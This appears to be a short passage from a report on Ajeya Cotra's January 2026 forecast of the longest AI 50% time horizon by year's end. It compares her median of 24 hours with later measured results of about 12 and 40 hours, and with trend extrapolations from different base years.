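On 14 January 2026, before joining METR, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and that rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

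Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours within weeks. Cotra didn't take the figure literally, since its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but by 5 March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, ten months before they were due.

The November result of about 40 hours is at her 80th percentile. It is more than twice what the long-run line implied and about 1.7 times her median, so her partial adjustment for recent growth reduced but did not eliminate the error. Extending the line from Opus 4.5 using only the data since 2023 would have given about 42 hours for the end of December, while using only the data since 2024 would have given about 116 hours.
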